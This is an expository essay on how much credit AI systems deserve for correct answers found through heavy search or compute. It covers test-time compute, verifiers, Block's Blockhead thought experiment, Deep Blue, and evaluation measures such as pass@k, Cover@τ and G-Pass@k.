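# Whether AI systems should be credited for solutions that required heavy search or compute

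## What search and compute add to an AI system's answer

In computing, search means generating and testing many candidates or partial solutions before settling on one. Chess programs worked this way for decades, and language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use search for some of their hardest tasks. A model given a programming task may write a correct program on the first try, or it may write a thousand programs and keep the one that passes the tests. The customer gets a working program either way. Benchmark designers, buyers and the engineers who train models all have to decide whether the two performances deserve the same credit, and they may reach different answers because they give credit for different things.

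### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI roughly estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

The model writes an answer one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The lower the temperature, the more the draws concentrate on the most likely tokens.

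Each token drawn depends on all the tokens before it, so one different token near the start can change everything that follows. A proof that opens with "Suppose n is even" will not continue like one that opens with "By induction". Two attempts at the same question therefore differ, where an attempt is one independent run of a system at a task, ending in an answer or a failure. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that outputs vary in practice even with the temperature set to zero, even though the software then always takes the most likely token. The company sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens and then split, according to a blogger's account, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. They differ because of rounding. The order in which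 the hardware adds up long lists of numbers depends on how many other requests it is handling, and a different order gives a slightly different sum.

A model has a success rate on each task, and a single run can give a misleading impression of it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and recommends running each task several times.

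### Ways to spend more on one question

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a system uses to answer a question after training. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the model write for longer before it answers. OpenAI says its reasoning models produce working notes of a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" per response. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of these tokens, so each doubling raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. A longer attempt gives the model room to catch its own mistakes. But it follows only one line of work, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can then recover from an early misconception only by revising itself.

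Running many attempts in parallel avoids this problem, but a person or program must then choose among the answers. A verifier checks each candidate answer. For example, a set of unit tests can run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Where no such check exists, the system can take a vote among its answers or have another model score them. Anthropic used a learned scoring model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and reached 84.8% with compute equivalent to 256 independent samples per question.

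Part of the credit for a successful search belongs to the verifier, because extra responses help only if a correct one can be identified. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses to each of 120 competition mathematics questions from each of 20 model configurations. The strongest configuration was right 75.6% of the time on a single response, and at least one of its 80 responses was correct for 91.7% of the questions. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy to only 78.3%, a gain of fewer than 3 of the 16 possible percentage points. Choosing the response whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model gave 65.8%, which is worse than using a single response.

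A system can also submit an answer, fail, and submit again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 999 submissions within one attempt. In one condition, called oracle feedback, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. In the other, it saw only a note that its answer had been saved. They compared the two on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives a system reported faults from Python projects and counts the ones it repairs without breaking anything else. Repeated submission improved scores on every benchmark where they tested it. Oracle feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repair. The result on Humanity's Last Exam should be interpreted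 with care, because a programmer can run tests on a repair, but someone who asks a model an expert question without knowing the answer cannot tell it whether it is correct.

Tree search uses compute to explore several partial solutions, scoring them, extending the promising ones and dropping the others. Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, chooses branches by their average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate, so it still explores branches it has rarely visited. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical gains at 10–40% over always taking the most likely token, in fields such as mathematics and programming where reliable checks exist. If the search drops every branch that leads to the right answer, further compute will not recover it.

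Teams of agents also share findings between their separate lines of work. *PaCoRe* (2026) runs one small model many times in parallel, condenses the findings into short messages, and gives those messages to the next round of runs. With about two million tokens per problem, a model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) scored 94.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest, against 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of that year. Extra runs alone did not always produce such gains, as a comparison model of the same size did not benefit from the added compute on a coding benchmark.

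Much of this machinery is in the harness, the software outside the model that gives it tools, memory and turns. For example, Claude Code is a harness that lets Claude read files and run tests on a programmer's computer. Anthropic treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together, so a high score may be partly due to a well-built search loop that another model could use just as well.

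All these methods use serial compute, parallel compute, or a mixture of the two. Serial compute goes into one long attempt, as when a model works on a single proof for two million tokens. Parallel compute goes into several independent attempts, such as twenty at the same proof with 100,000 tokens each. Neither is always better. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick attempts, with visible tests to choose among them, to one attempt with long reasoning. On the coding benchmark MBPP+, the eight attempts came within 0.2 percentage points of the long attempt's accuracy and used less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the long attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and also faster. On LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and used about the same resources.

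Whether continuing a session or starting new ones helps more also depends on the token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. At the smaller budgets, continuing the same session could improve solutions faster than starting new ones, but at the largest, new sessions helped every system more when the benchmarks were combined.

Extra compute sometimes fails to improve an answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. On this benchmark, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens and lowered the average score by 1.0 point, a change within the range of chance. Merging three runs tripled the compute and changed the score by at most half a point. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, so some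 runs were better, but the system had no way to identify them.

The last term is the budget, which is the limit on tokens, attempts, money or time that an evaluation allows for a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

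### Three things that credit can mean

We can compare the earlier program, which passed its tests after 1,000 independent attempts, with one that another system wrote on its first try.

The result is one thing to credit. A program found through heavy search may be identical to one written on the first try, and if it does what it should, it is just as good. The search cost more, which matters to whoever pays for it, but that doesn't make the code worse. Anthropic takes this view for cases where one working solution is enough, while noting that in coding, success on the first try is often what matters.

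The "if" in that argument matters, because tests cover only part of what a program must do. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 produces a faulty program that passes the tests. If a system writes a correct program in nine of ten attempts, only about one in 900 of its passing programs is faulty, so a pass is almost proof that the program is correct. If a system writes a correct program only once in 1,000 attempts, half of its passing programs are faulty. A long search is therefore a reason to check the result more carefully, but only until the check is good enough.

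Credit can also mean taking the result as evidence of what the system can do, and a first-try success is stronger evidence than one success in 1,000 attempts. One success in 1,000 attempts suggests a success rate of around 0.1%, so a single attempt at a new task of the same difficulty would almost certainly fail. Another 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of including a correct program (1 − 0.999^1000, a calculation that the measure pass@k generalises), but the user would still need tests to find it. A first-try success is also only one observation, but it makes a success rate of 0.1% very hard to believe.

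Whether a 0.1% success rate counts as an ability depends on the definition. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether a correct answer lies within the range of what the model produces. The paper counts a model as capable if its success rate is above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The program in the example is at the bottom of that range, so whether it counts as capable depends on the threshold chosen.

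An older distinction helps explain why researchers use such a lenient standard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) contrasts competence, the possession of a capability, with performance, its successful display, and warns that a failure to perform does not prove a lack of competence. An evaluator who allows 1,000 attempts instead of one will miss less of what the model can do, but will also learn less about what to expect from an ordinary run. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly notes that counting the mazes an agent solves is easy, but inferring a "maze-solving ability" that predicts results on new mazes requires knowing how success varies with difficulty. With heavy search, one would also want to know how success varies with the number of attempts.

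The remaining sense of credit applies to training, where developers reward a model's successful attempts so that it will produce more like them. Search also uses rewards, but Wei and colleagues stress that these guide the work on one problem without changing the model, while rewards during training make lasting changes to its parameters. In the example, the same passed test could be used both to select one program from 1,000 and to train the model to write such programs more often.

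Whether training should reinforce a winning attempt depends on how the attempt succeeded. If it used a sound method that the model rarely tries, reinforcing it could make a rare success common. If it was a fluke or exploited a gap in the tests, training would spread the fault to other tasks. The effect also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and one works. If the drafts were separate attempts, the reward goes to the one that worked. If the model wrote them all within one long attempt, testing as it went, the reward also reinforces the habit of drafting and testing, which is valuable on a hard problem with good tests but wastes money on an easy one.

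### Compute becomes a setting

These distinctions mattered less for earlier chatbots, since most evaluations consisted of one prompt and one response. Reasoning models changed that by letting people adjust how much work the model does. OpenAI's o1 offered three levels of effort, according to the newsletter article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, and in February 2025 Anthropic let developers set a "thinking budget" in tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has five levels, from low to max, which ordinary users can choose from a menu next to the send button. OpenAI's current models have a similar scale, and some add a "pro" mode that does more work on each answer and charges for it.

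At higher effort settings, Claude reasons for longer, reads more files, runs more checks and gets further through a task before it returns to the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Effort*, describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget, and notes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking from its predecessor at the same level. Two scores reported "at high effort" may therefore reflect quite different amounts of work.

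The same documentation advises users of Fable 5.2 to start at the high setting and reserve max for measuring the model's peak performance and for rare tasks where time and tokens do not matter. A published score and a customer's everyday answer can therefore come from the same model at different settings. Whoever runs the test now decides how much search goes into a score, and a reader who does not know the setting cannot tell what is being credited.

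## Does it matter how a correct answer was found?

The number of tries behind a correct answer matters most when someone takes the answer as evidence of ability. People who want to discount answers from heavy search often have an argument like this one in mind:

1. A success shows an ability only if the ability explains the success.
2. A system that tries every candidate succeeds without ability, as long as a verifier picks out the right answer.
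3. So the more a success owes to the number of tries, the less ability it shows.

The claim about explanation holds up against most objections. The claim about trying everything is true in principle but applies to few of the tasks people now give AI systems, which limits the conclusion's scope.

### When ability does not explain a success

The simplest case is a correct answer found by luck. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a hypothetical program that takes two single-digit numbers and returns a random number from 0 to 18. It returns the right sum about one time in 19, but we would not say that it can add, because it has no procedure for adding.

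Repeating the test soon exposes luck of this kind, but it is harder to tell when reliable success doesn't come from skill. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, Black on one board and White on the other. Jones copies each opponent's moves across to the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. He is certain to take one point from the two games and his moves look brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own skill.

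Block's main example is a machine that converses. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes a test of thinking if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. Based on this test, one could define intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the other party types. Block tried to refute this definition with a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

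The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through all of these conversations and keeps those in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the conversations they keep. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

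This machine could carry on any conversation for an hour. Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers had thought of all its clever replies. The machine is often called "Blockhead", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that many people present it as a decisive objection to the test. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He wanted to exclude only certain kinds of processing, such as matching strings against a list, and accepted that Martians who reasoned quite differently from people could still be intelligent. He would call the machine just as unintelligent if its stored replies had come together by cosmic accident, without any programmers.

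Blockhead supports the claim that ability must explain success, but it is an awkward example for anyone who distrusts search, because it produces each reply on the first try. Šekrst and Skansi say that a huge lookup table feels like cheating because it has packed all the computation into its code. Similarly, a language model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers in training may answer those questions from memory on the first try, so needing few tries is not enough to establish ability.

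Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion about inner processes. He argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He borrows Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. The difficulty is that Block designed the machine to reply as sensibly as a person. A behaviourist might point out that the machine cannot reply once its hour of conversation is over, but Block had already answered that people have a limit too, since they die.

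This dispute matters less for evaluating AI systems than it seems. Block would have the evaluator look inside the system, while Ben-Yami's view suggests looking more closely at what it does, but both allow that a good performance on one set of questions can mislead. Without settling what intelligence is, an evaluator can change the numbers or the wording, or set a longer task. These changes will often separate a system that can solve a kind of problem from one that has stored some answers.

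### What trying everything would cost

Suppose the random adder never repeats a guess and is given a verifier that rejects wrong sums. It now always returns the right sum, after ten guesses on average. But a verifier that recognises the sum of any two digits must in effect be able to add, so the system still has that ability, in the verifier.

The claim that a system can succeed without ability is more interesting when solutions are much easier to check than to find. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recalls a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel about the search for mathematical proofs. A computer can quickly check whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines. It could find a proof n binary digits long by checking all 2^n strings of that length. Given enough time, it would find every theorem with such a proof without any mathematical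 insight.

Trying every candidate can find a correct answer without any ability only when there are few candidates. There are about 10^301 binary strings of length 1,000, and a computer that checked a billion a second would get through fewer than 10^17 in a year.

The share of possible answers that are correct varies enormously from one test to another. In AIME, an American mathematics contest that AI developers use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A system that may submit 1,000 answers, and learns each time whether it was right, will always succeed even if it knows no mathematics. A program of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10^1000 possible strings. Many different programs would pass the tests, but they are such a tiny share of the strings that random typing would never produce one. So a model that writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts,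 unlike a system that guesses an AIME answer in 1,000 attempts, has eliminated nearly all the wrong answers before the verifier checks anything.

In a related argument, Aaronson notes that a computer could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a finite table. He assumes that two parties exchange at most some fixed number of bits before one decides that the other is conscious, and suggests 10^20 as a generous limit. The table would list every possible history of the conversation up to that limit, together with what a particular person would do next. But each additional bit doubles the number of possible histories, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and would not fit in the observable universe. Pruss (2024) describes a similar machine and draws the same conclusion about its memory.

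This argument assumes a cap on the length of the exchange and a definite next action for every history, but nothing about minds. Aaronson was arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers could not reproduce the understanding of human mathematicians. Aaronson wanted to show that a finite table proves the task is computable, so anyone who thinks a machine could never pass the test must argue about the resources it would need.

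Treating success with feasible resources as a sign of a mind requires a further argument. A compact program cannot have stored all its replies, so something else must explain them, and the natural explanation is that the program represents concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson credits this argument to critics of the philosopher John Searle. He finds it extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, and nobody has proved that a compact program must work this way. An evaluator can rely on a weaker argument. If a system succeeds with far less time and memory than exhaustive methods would need, exhaustive methods do not explain its success, and something must be guiding it.

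Block knew that his machine was impractical, since an hour's conversation allows an estimated 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, because one possible counterexample refutes a definition. It is less useful for interpreting a benchmark score, which requires explaining why an existing machine succeeded.

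Block also considered a repair to the definition, on which an intelligent system must give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. It drew on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described averting this explosion as the task of intelligence. Block objected that people may not qualify if a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some efficient variant of his own machine might qualify. He added that accepting the repair concedes his main point anyway, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the system. I think he is right, and the same point applies to anyone who adjusts a score for compute.

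Such an evaluator has already agreed that a right answer does not settle the credit by itself.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends behavioural tests on physical grounds. He grants that a memorising machine is conceivable and uses random sampling to estimate how long a conversation would expose a real one. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible exchanges, the chance that it handles three-quarters of a random sample is below about 1 in 500 for 100 exchanges, and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that does well on the sample must therefore be able to handle a large share of everything the judge might have typed, and a memorising machine would need to store all of that.

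Shieber generously estimates the storage capacity of the universe at 10^200 bits. That is roughly 2^670, so the memory runs out at conversations of about 670 bits. At five bits per English word, this is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a five-minute conversation would exhaust it. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also accounts for the time signals need to cross such a vast memory. Its calculations give a limit of about 27 seconds at one bit per Planck volume, an extreme overestimate of what matter can store. A machine one mile in radius with a more realistic density would last less than six seconds.

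Shieber argues that Block has not disproved the claim that passing the Turing test proves intelligence, but he does not make that claim himself. His defence also relies on the judge being free to ask anything. A fixed public test lacks this protection, because a table of only 500 rows can hold the answers to 500 published benchmark questions.

### How much of the work did the search do?

If success within feasible resources shows guidance, the next step is to measure how much. Suppose that exactly one of a million candidates is correct, that all are equally likely, and that the verifier reports only whether a candidate is right. A blind search that never repeats itself needs about 500,000 tries on average. A system that needs 100 has reduced the number of tries by a factor of 5,000. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so the system has log2(5,000), or about 12.3 bits,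 of guidance. Going from 100 tries to one would take another 6.6 bits. By this measure, search made up for about a third of the 18.9 bits needed to find the answer in one try.

More tries mean less ability here when we compare systems on the same problem. A rival that needed ten tries would have 3.3 bits more guidance than the system that took 100. Across different problems, the number of tries can be badly misleading. A blind guesser choosing among four options needs 2.5 tries on average, so a system that always picks the right one first has only 1.3 bits of guidance per question, much less than the system that took 100 tries has shown.

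The measure has two weaknesses. It depends on the list of candidates. If anyone could see at a glance that only 10,000 of the million were plausible, the fair comparison would be with 5,000 blind tries, and the guidance would fall to 5.6 bits. It also ignores how much compute each try takes. A system that spends 5,000 times as much compute choosing each candidate saves no compute overall.

The verifier can also supply guidance. If the candidates are numbers and the verifier answers each wrong guess with "too high" or "too low", a solver with no prior knowledge of where the answer lies can find it in at most 20 guesses by halving the range each time. The score in bits also doesn't show where the information came from, since a model that read the answer in its training data would get it on the first try and score the full 18.9 bits.

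People search too. Mathematicians fill notebooks with failed attempts, and chess players consider moves that they then reject. Good searchers differ from poor ones in how they choose what to try and how they use each failure. Aaronson gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no hole shared. A person sees at once that this is impossible. The standard solving programs of 2011, given the same problem as a logical formula, would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. Some researchers build this difference into their definition of intelligence. François Chollet, for example, defines it as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

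Effort can increase the credit people receive. Bradford (2016), in *Achievement*, lists winning at chess, running a marathon and writing a novel as achievements. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that reaching a summit seems to have more value the harder the climb was. This is compatible with discounting an answer for the number of tries it took. A student who solves a problem after forty failures may have achieved more than a classmate who saw the answer immediately, but has given weaker evidence of being able to solve the next one quickly.

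### Deep Blue and the case of chess

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, while IBM estimated that Kasparov could examine about three. If heavy search reduces the credit a system deserves, Deep Blue should get very little for its win.

Deep Blue examined only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means about 3 × 10^18 lines. Examining them all at 200 million a second would take more than 500 years. Deep Blue reached roughly that depth in about three minutes, in which it could examine about 36 billion positions. It did so largely by pruning, which meant that once it found a reply that refuted a move, it stopped examining other replies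 to that move. Pruning saves the most when a program looks at the best moves first, and this takes some knowledge of chess.

By the measure above, Deep Blue cut the work by a factor of nearly 100 million, or about 26 bits. Kasparov played at a similar level while looking at about 70 million times fewer positions, a further reduction of about 26 bits. These rough figures put Deep Blue far from both blind search and Kasparov.

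Some of Deep Blue's moves needed no search because they came from its opening book, a stored collection of prepared moves. The knight sacrifice that set up its win in the final game, perhaps the boldest-looking move of the match, was one of them. On Block's reasoning, the credit for it belongs to the people who put it in the book. This objection does not work for positions that nobody had prepared. Block accepts that if designers give a machine general methods for solving problems and it becomes intelligent as a result, the intelligence is the machine's own.

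Commentators disagreed about what the win meant. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in the *New York Times* that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it does not flap its wings. He called it a little bit intelligent, within a very narrow field. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison a year earlier, after Deep Blue won a game in its first match against Kasparov. He said he used to believe chess required thought, but now realised that one could play it without thinking, just as one can fly without flapping.

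IBM denied on its website that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence and stressed the machine's computing power. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in *Science* that the field had pursued chess as a sport and learned too little about intelligence from it. But Kasparov wrote in 1996 that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. During the 1997 match, he found some of the machine's play so human that he suspected someone had intervened, which IBM denied.

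McDermott and Hofstadter agreed on how Deep Blue worked but differed on whether "thinking" refers to what a system accomplishes or to the way people accomplish it. On either view, Deep Blue's ability to win chess games was real, since it could win repeatedly and from new positions. The method matters more for predicting what else a player can do. A person who beats the world champion has probably developed habits of planning and learning that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue's search and chess knowledge gave no reason to expect it to do anything else well.

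In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo used tree search, but neural networks chose which moves to explore and judged the resulting positions. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Kieval (2023) argues in *Artificial achievements* that the victory over Lee has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement belongs to the system itself. But Bradford traces the intrinsic value of achievements to the exercise of distinctively human capacities, so AlphaGo's win might be an achievement without that value.

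## Counting a success among many attempts

The usual score for a system that gets several tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. It became common after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. The test set, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems written for the paper, each with a handful of unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100.

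If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems. Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts at each, Codex would almost certainly solve the easiest, and would have an 84% chance on the middle one and a 5% chance on the hardest. With 100 attempts, its chance on the hardest would rise to 39%.

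### Estimating pass@k from a fixed number of runs

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Making exactly k attempts and noting whether any passed gives only a yes or no for each problem, so the result varies a lot between runs of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them in the estimate.

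Suppose that n attempts produced c correct answers. Now pick k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of these picks contain only failures. The estimate is the share of picks with at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of ten attempts are correct and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts. In 56 of these, all three attempts fail, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 1 − 56/120, or 0.533.

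This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any three of the ten attempts, chosen in advance, have a (1 − p)^3 chance of all failing. The fraction 56/120 is the share of the 120 possible choices in which all three attempts failed. Since that chance is the same for every choice, the fraction equals (1 − p)^3 on average, even though the choices overlap.

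Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula, instead of counting, underestimates pass@3 on average. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 0.488. If the true success rate is 0.2, that is exactly right, but often one or three of the ten attempts will succeed instead of two. With one success the shortcut gives 0.271, which is 0.217 too low, and with three it gives 0.657, which is only 0.169 too high. The errors are unequal because the curve flattens as the success rate rises. Over all possible outcomes of ten attempts, the shortcut averages 0.451.

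The error shrinks as n grows, which makes comparisons unfair. A laboratory that made more attempts per problem would report a higher score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that some of the error remained even when n was more than five times k.

Interpreting a pass@k score also requires knowing the temperature and whether the attempts were independent. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because only one of the 100 has to be right and variety helps. When a system shares findings between its attempts, an evaluator can still calculate the score, but Hariri and colleagues point out that it then describes only the answers already collected and doesn't predict the results of k new attempts.

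### What pass@k gives credit for

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. One always solves half the problems on a benchmark and never solves the rest. The other has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both score 0.5 with a single attempt. The first model still scores 0.5 however many attempts it gets, because it solves the same problems every time. The second reaches 0.75 with two attempts and 0.999 with ten.

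Whether the even-chance model deserves the higher score depends on how its answers are used. If the problems are theorems and a proof checker reads every attempt, it is much better, because it will prove nearly everything within ten tries. Someone who asks each question once and cannot check the answer can expect the same number of correct answers from either model, but might prefer the certain one because it is possible to learn which problems it can handle.

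When no attempt succeeds, pass@k is zero, but the model's true success rate may be higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 128 failures, the success rate is probably below about 2.3%. They treat a model as incapable of solving a problem below that rate and as reliably capable above 12.5%, the rate at which eight attempts produce one success on average. They call the range in between transitional.

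These boundaries are conventions, like the threshold in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average would be incapable of solving it by Wang and colleagues' definition, but would have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### Lucky guesses

A more serious problem is that pass@k can be high for a system with no ability. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, blind guessing has a pass@k of 9.5% at k = 100, 63% at k = 1,000 and 99% at k = 5,000. The figure at k = 1,000 is below 100% because independent guesses sometimes repeat.

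Guessing succeeds sooner when there are fewer possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. Before any specialised training, the model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 values would reach 97% after 100 attempts.

On multiple-choice questions, the measure can rank a guesser above a competent model. SuperGPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level questions with up to ten options each. Hariri and colleagues had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answer 3,600 of its questions 80 times each. At its high reasoning setting, the model was right 45% of the time and had a pass@80 of 82%. Someone choosing options at random would have a pass@80 of more than 99.9%. The model scores lower because it often repeats the same wrong answer, whereas random choices are spread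 across all the options.

Long answers are much harder to guess. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with a range of models. They note that unlimited attempts would give a perfect score to any model that assigns every text a nonzero probability. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Neither it nor any larger Pythia model solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code. The length of the answers probably contributed too.

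Guessing has become a central issue in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, because key evidence comes from scores at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each problem. One proposed measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

### Asking for more than one success

The simplest fix is to keep k, the number of attempts, small. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recommend values between 2 and 32. They argue that a very large k makes flawed reasoning more likely to reach the right answer by chance and blurs the differences between models. This limit works well for AIME, where 32 blind guesses include the right answer only 3% of the time, but not for questions with 30 possible answers,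 where they include it 66% of the time, or with four options, where they almost always do. A small k also hides rare successes, which may be what someone with a good verifier is looking for. Reporting the score for blind guessing next to the model's would help readers more than a fixed limit on k.

Another approach measures how reliably a model solves each problem. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.8, for example, a problem counts only if the model solves it in at least 80% of its attempts. The even-chance model has a Cover@τ of 100% for every τ up to 0.5 and zero above that, while the certain model stays at 50% throughout.

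Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). This is because a problem with success rate p counts towards Cover@τ for every τ up to p, and integrating the weight from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, the problem's pass@k. When k is 1, all values of τ have equal weight. When k is 10, 65% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.1, and when k is 100, more than 99% falls below 0.05. At k = 100, a problem that the model solves one time in 20 therefore gets almost as much credit as one it always solves.

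The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on symbolic integration, along with five versions of it that they had trained with different reinforcement learning methods. The version trained with GRPO, a widely used method, had the highest average accuracy, 59.7%, and solved the most problems at a reliability of 20%. At a reliability of 80%, it ranked third, solving 48.7% of the problems, while the top version solved 56.3%.

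Cover@τ has its own drawbacks. Evaluators have to choose a τ above the success rate of guessing. Guesses among four options are right 25% of the time, so a guesser would get full marks at τ = 0.2. The measure also needs many attempts per problem. With only ten, a model with a true success rate of 70% has a 38% chance of succeeding at least eight times and appearing to meet an 80% standard. Any threshold high enough to exclude guessing also excludes a proof that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts.

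Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, also score batches of k attempts but can require more than one success. Their measure, G-Pass@k, is the probability that at least a proportion τ of the k attempts are correct. It is again estimated by counting picks. In the earlier example, with two correct answers in ten attempts and k = 3, 64 of the 120 picks contain at least one success, eight contain two, and none contain three. The score is therefore 0.533 if one success is enough, 0.067 if two are required, and zero if three are required. Pass@k is the most lenient case, and the strictest requires all k attempts to succeed, which has probability p^k for a single problem.

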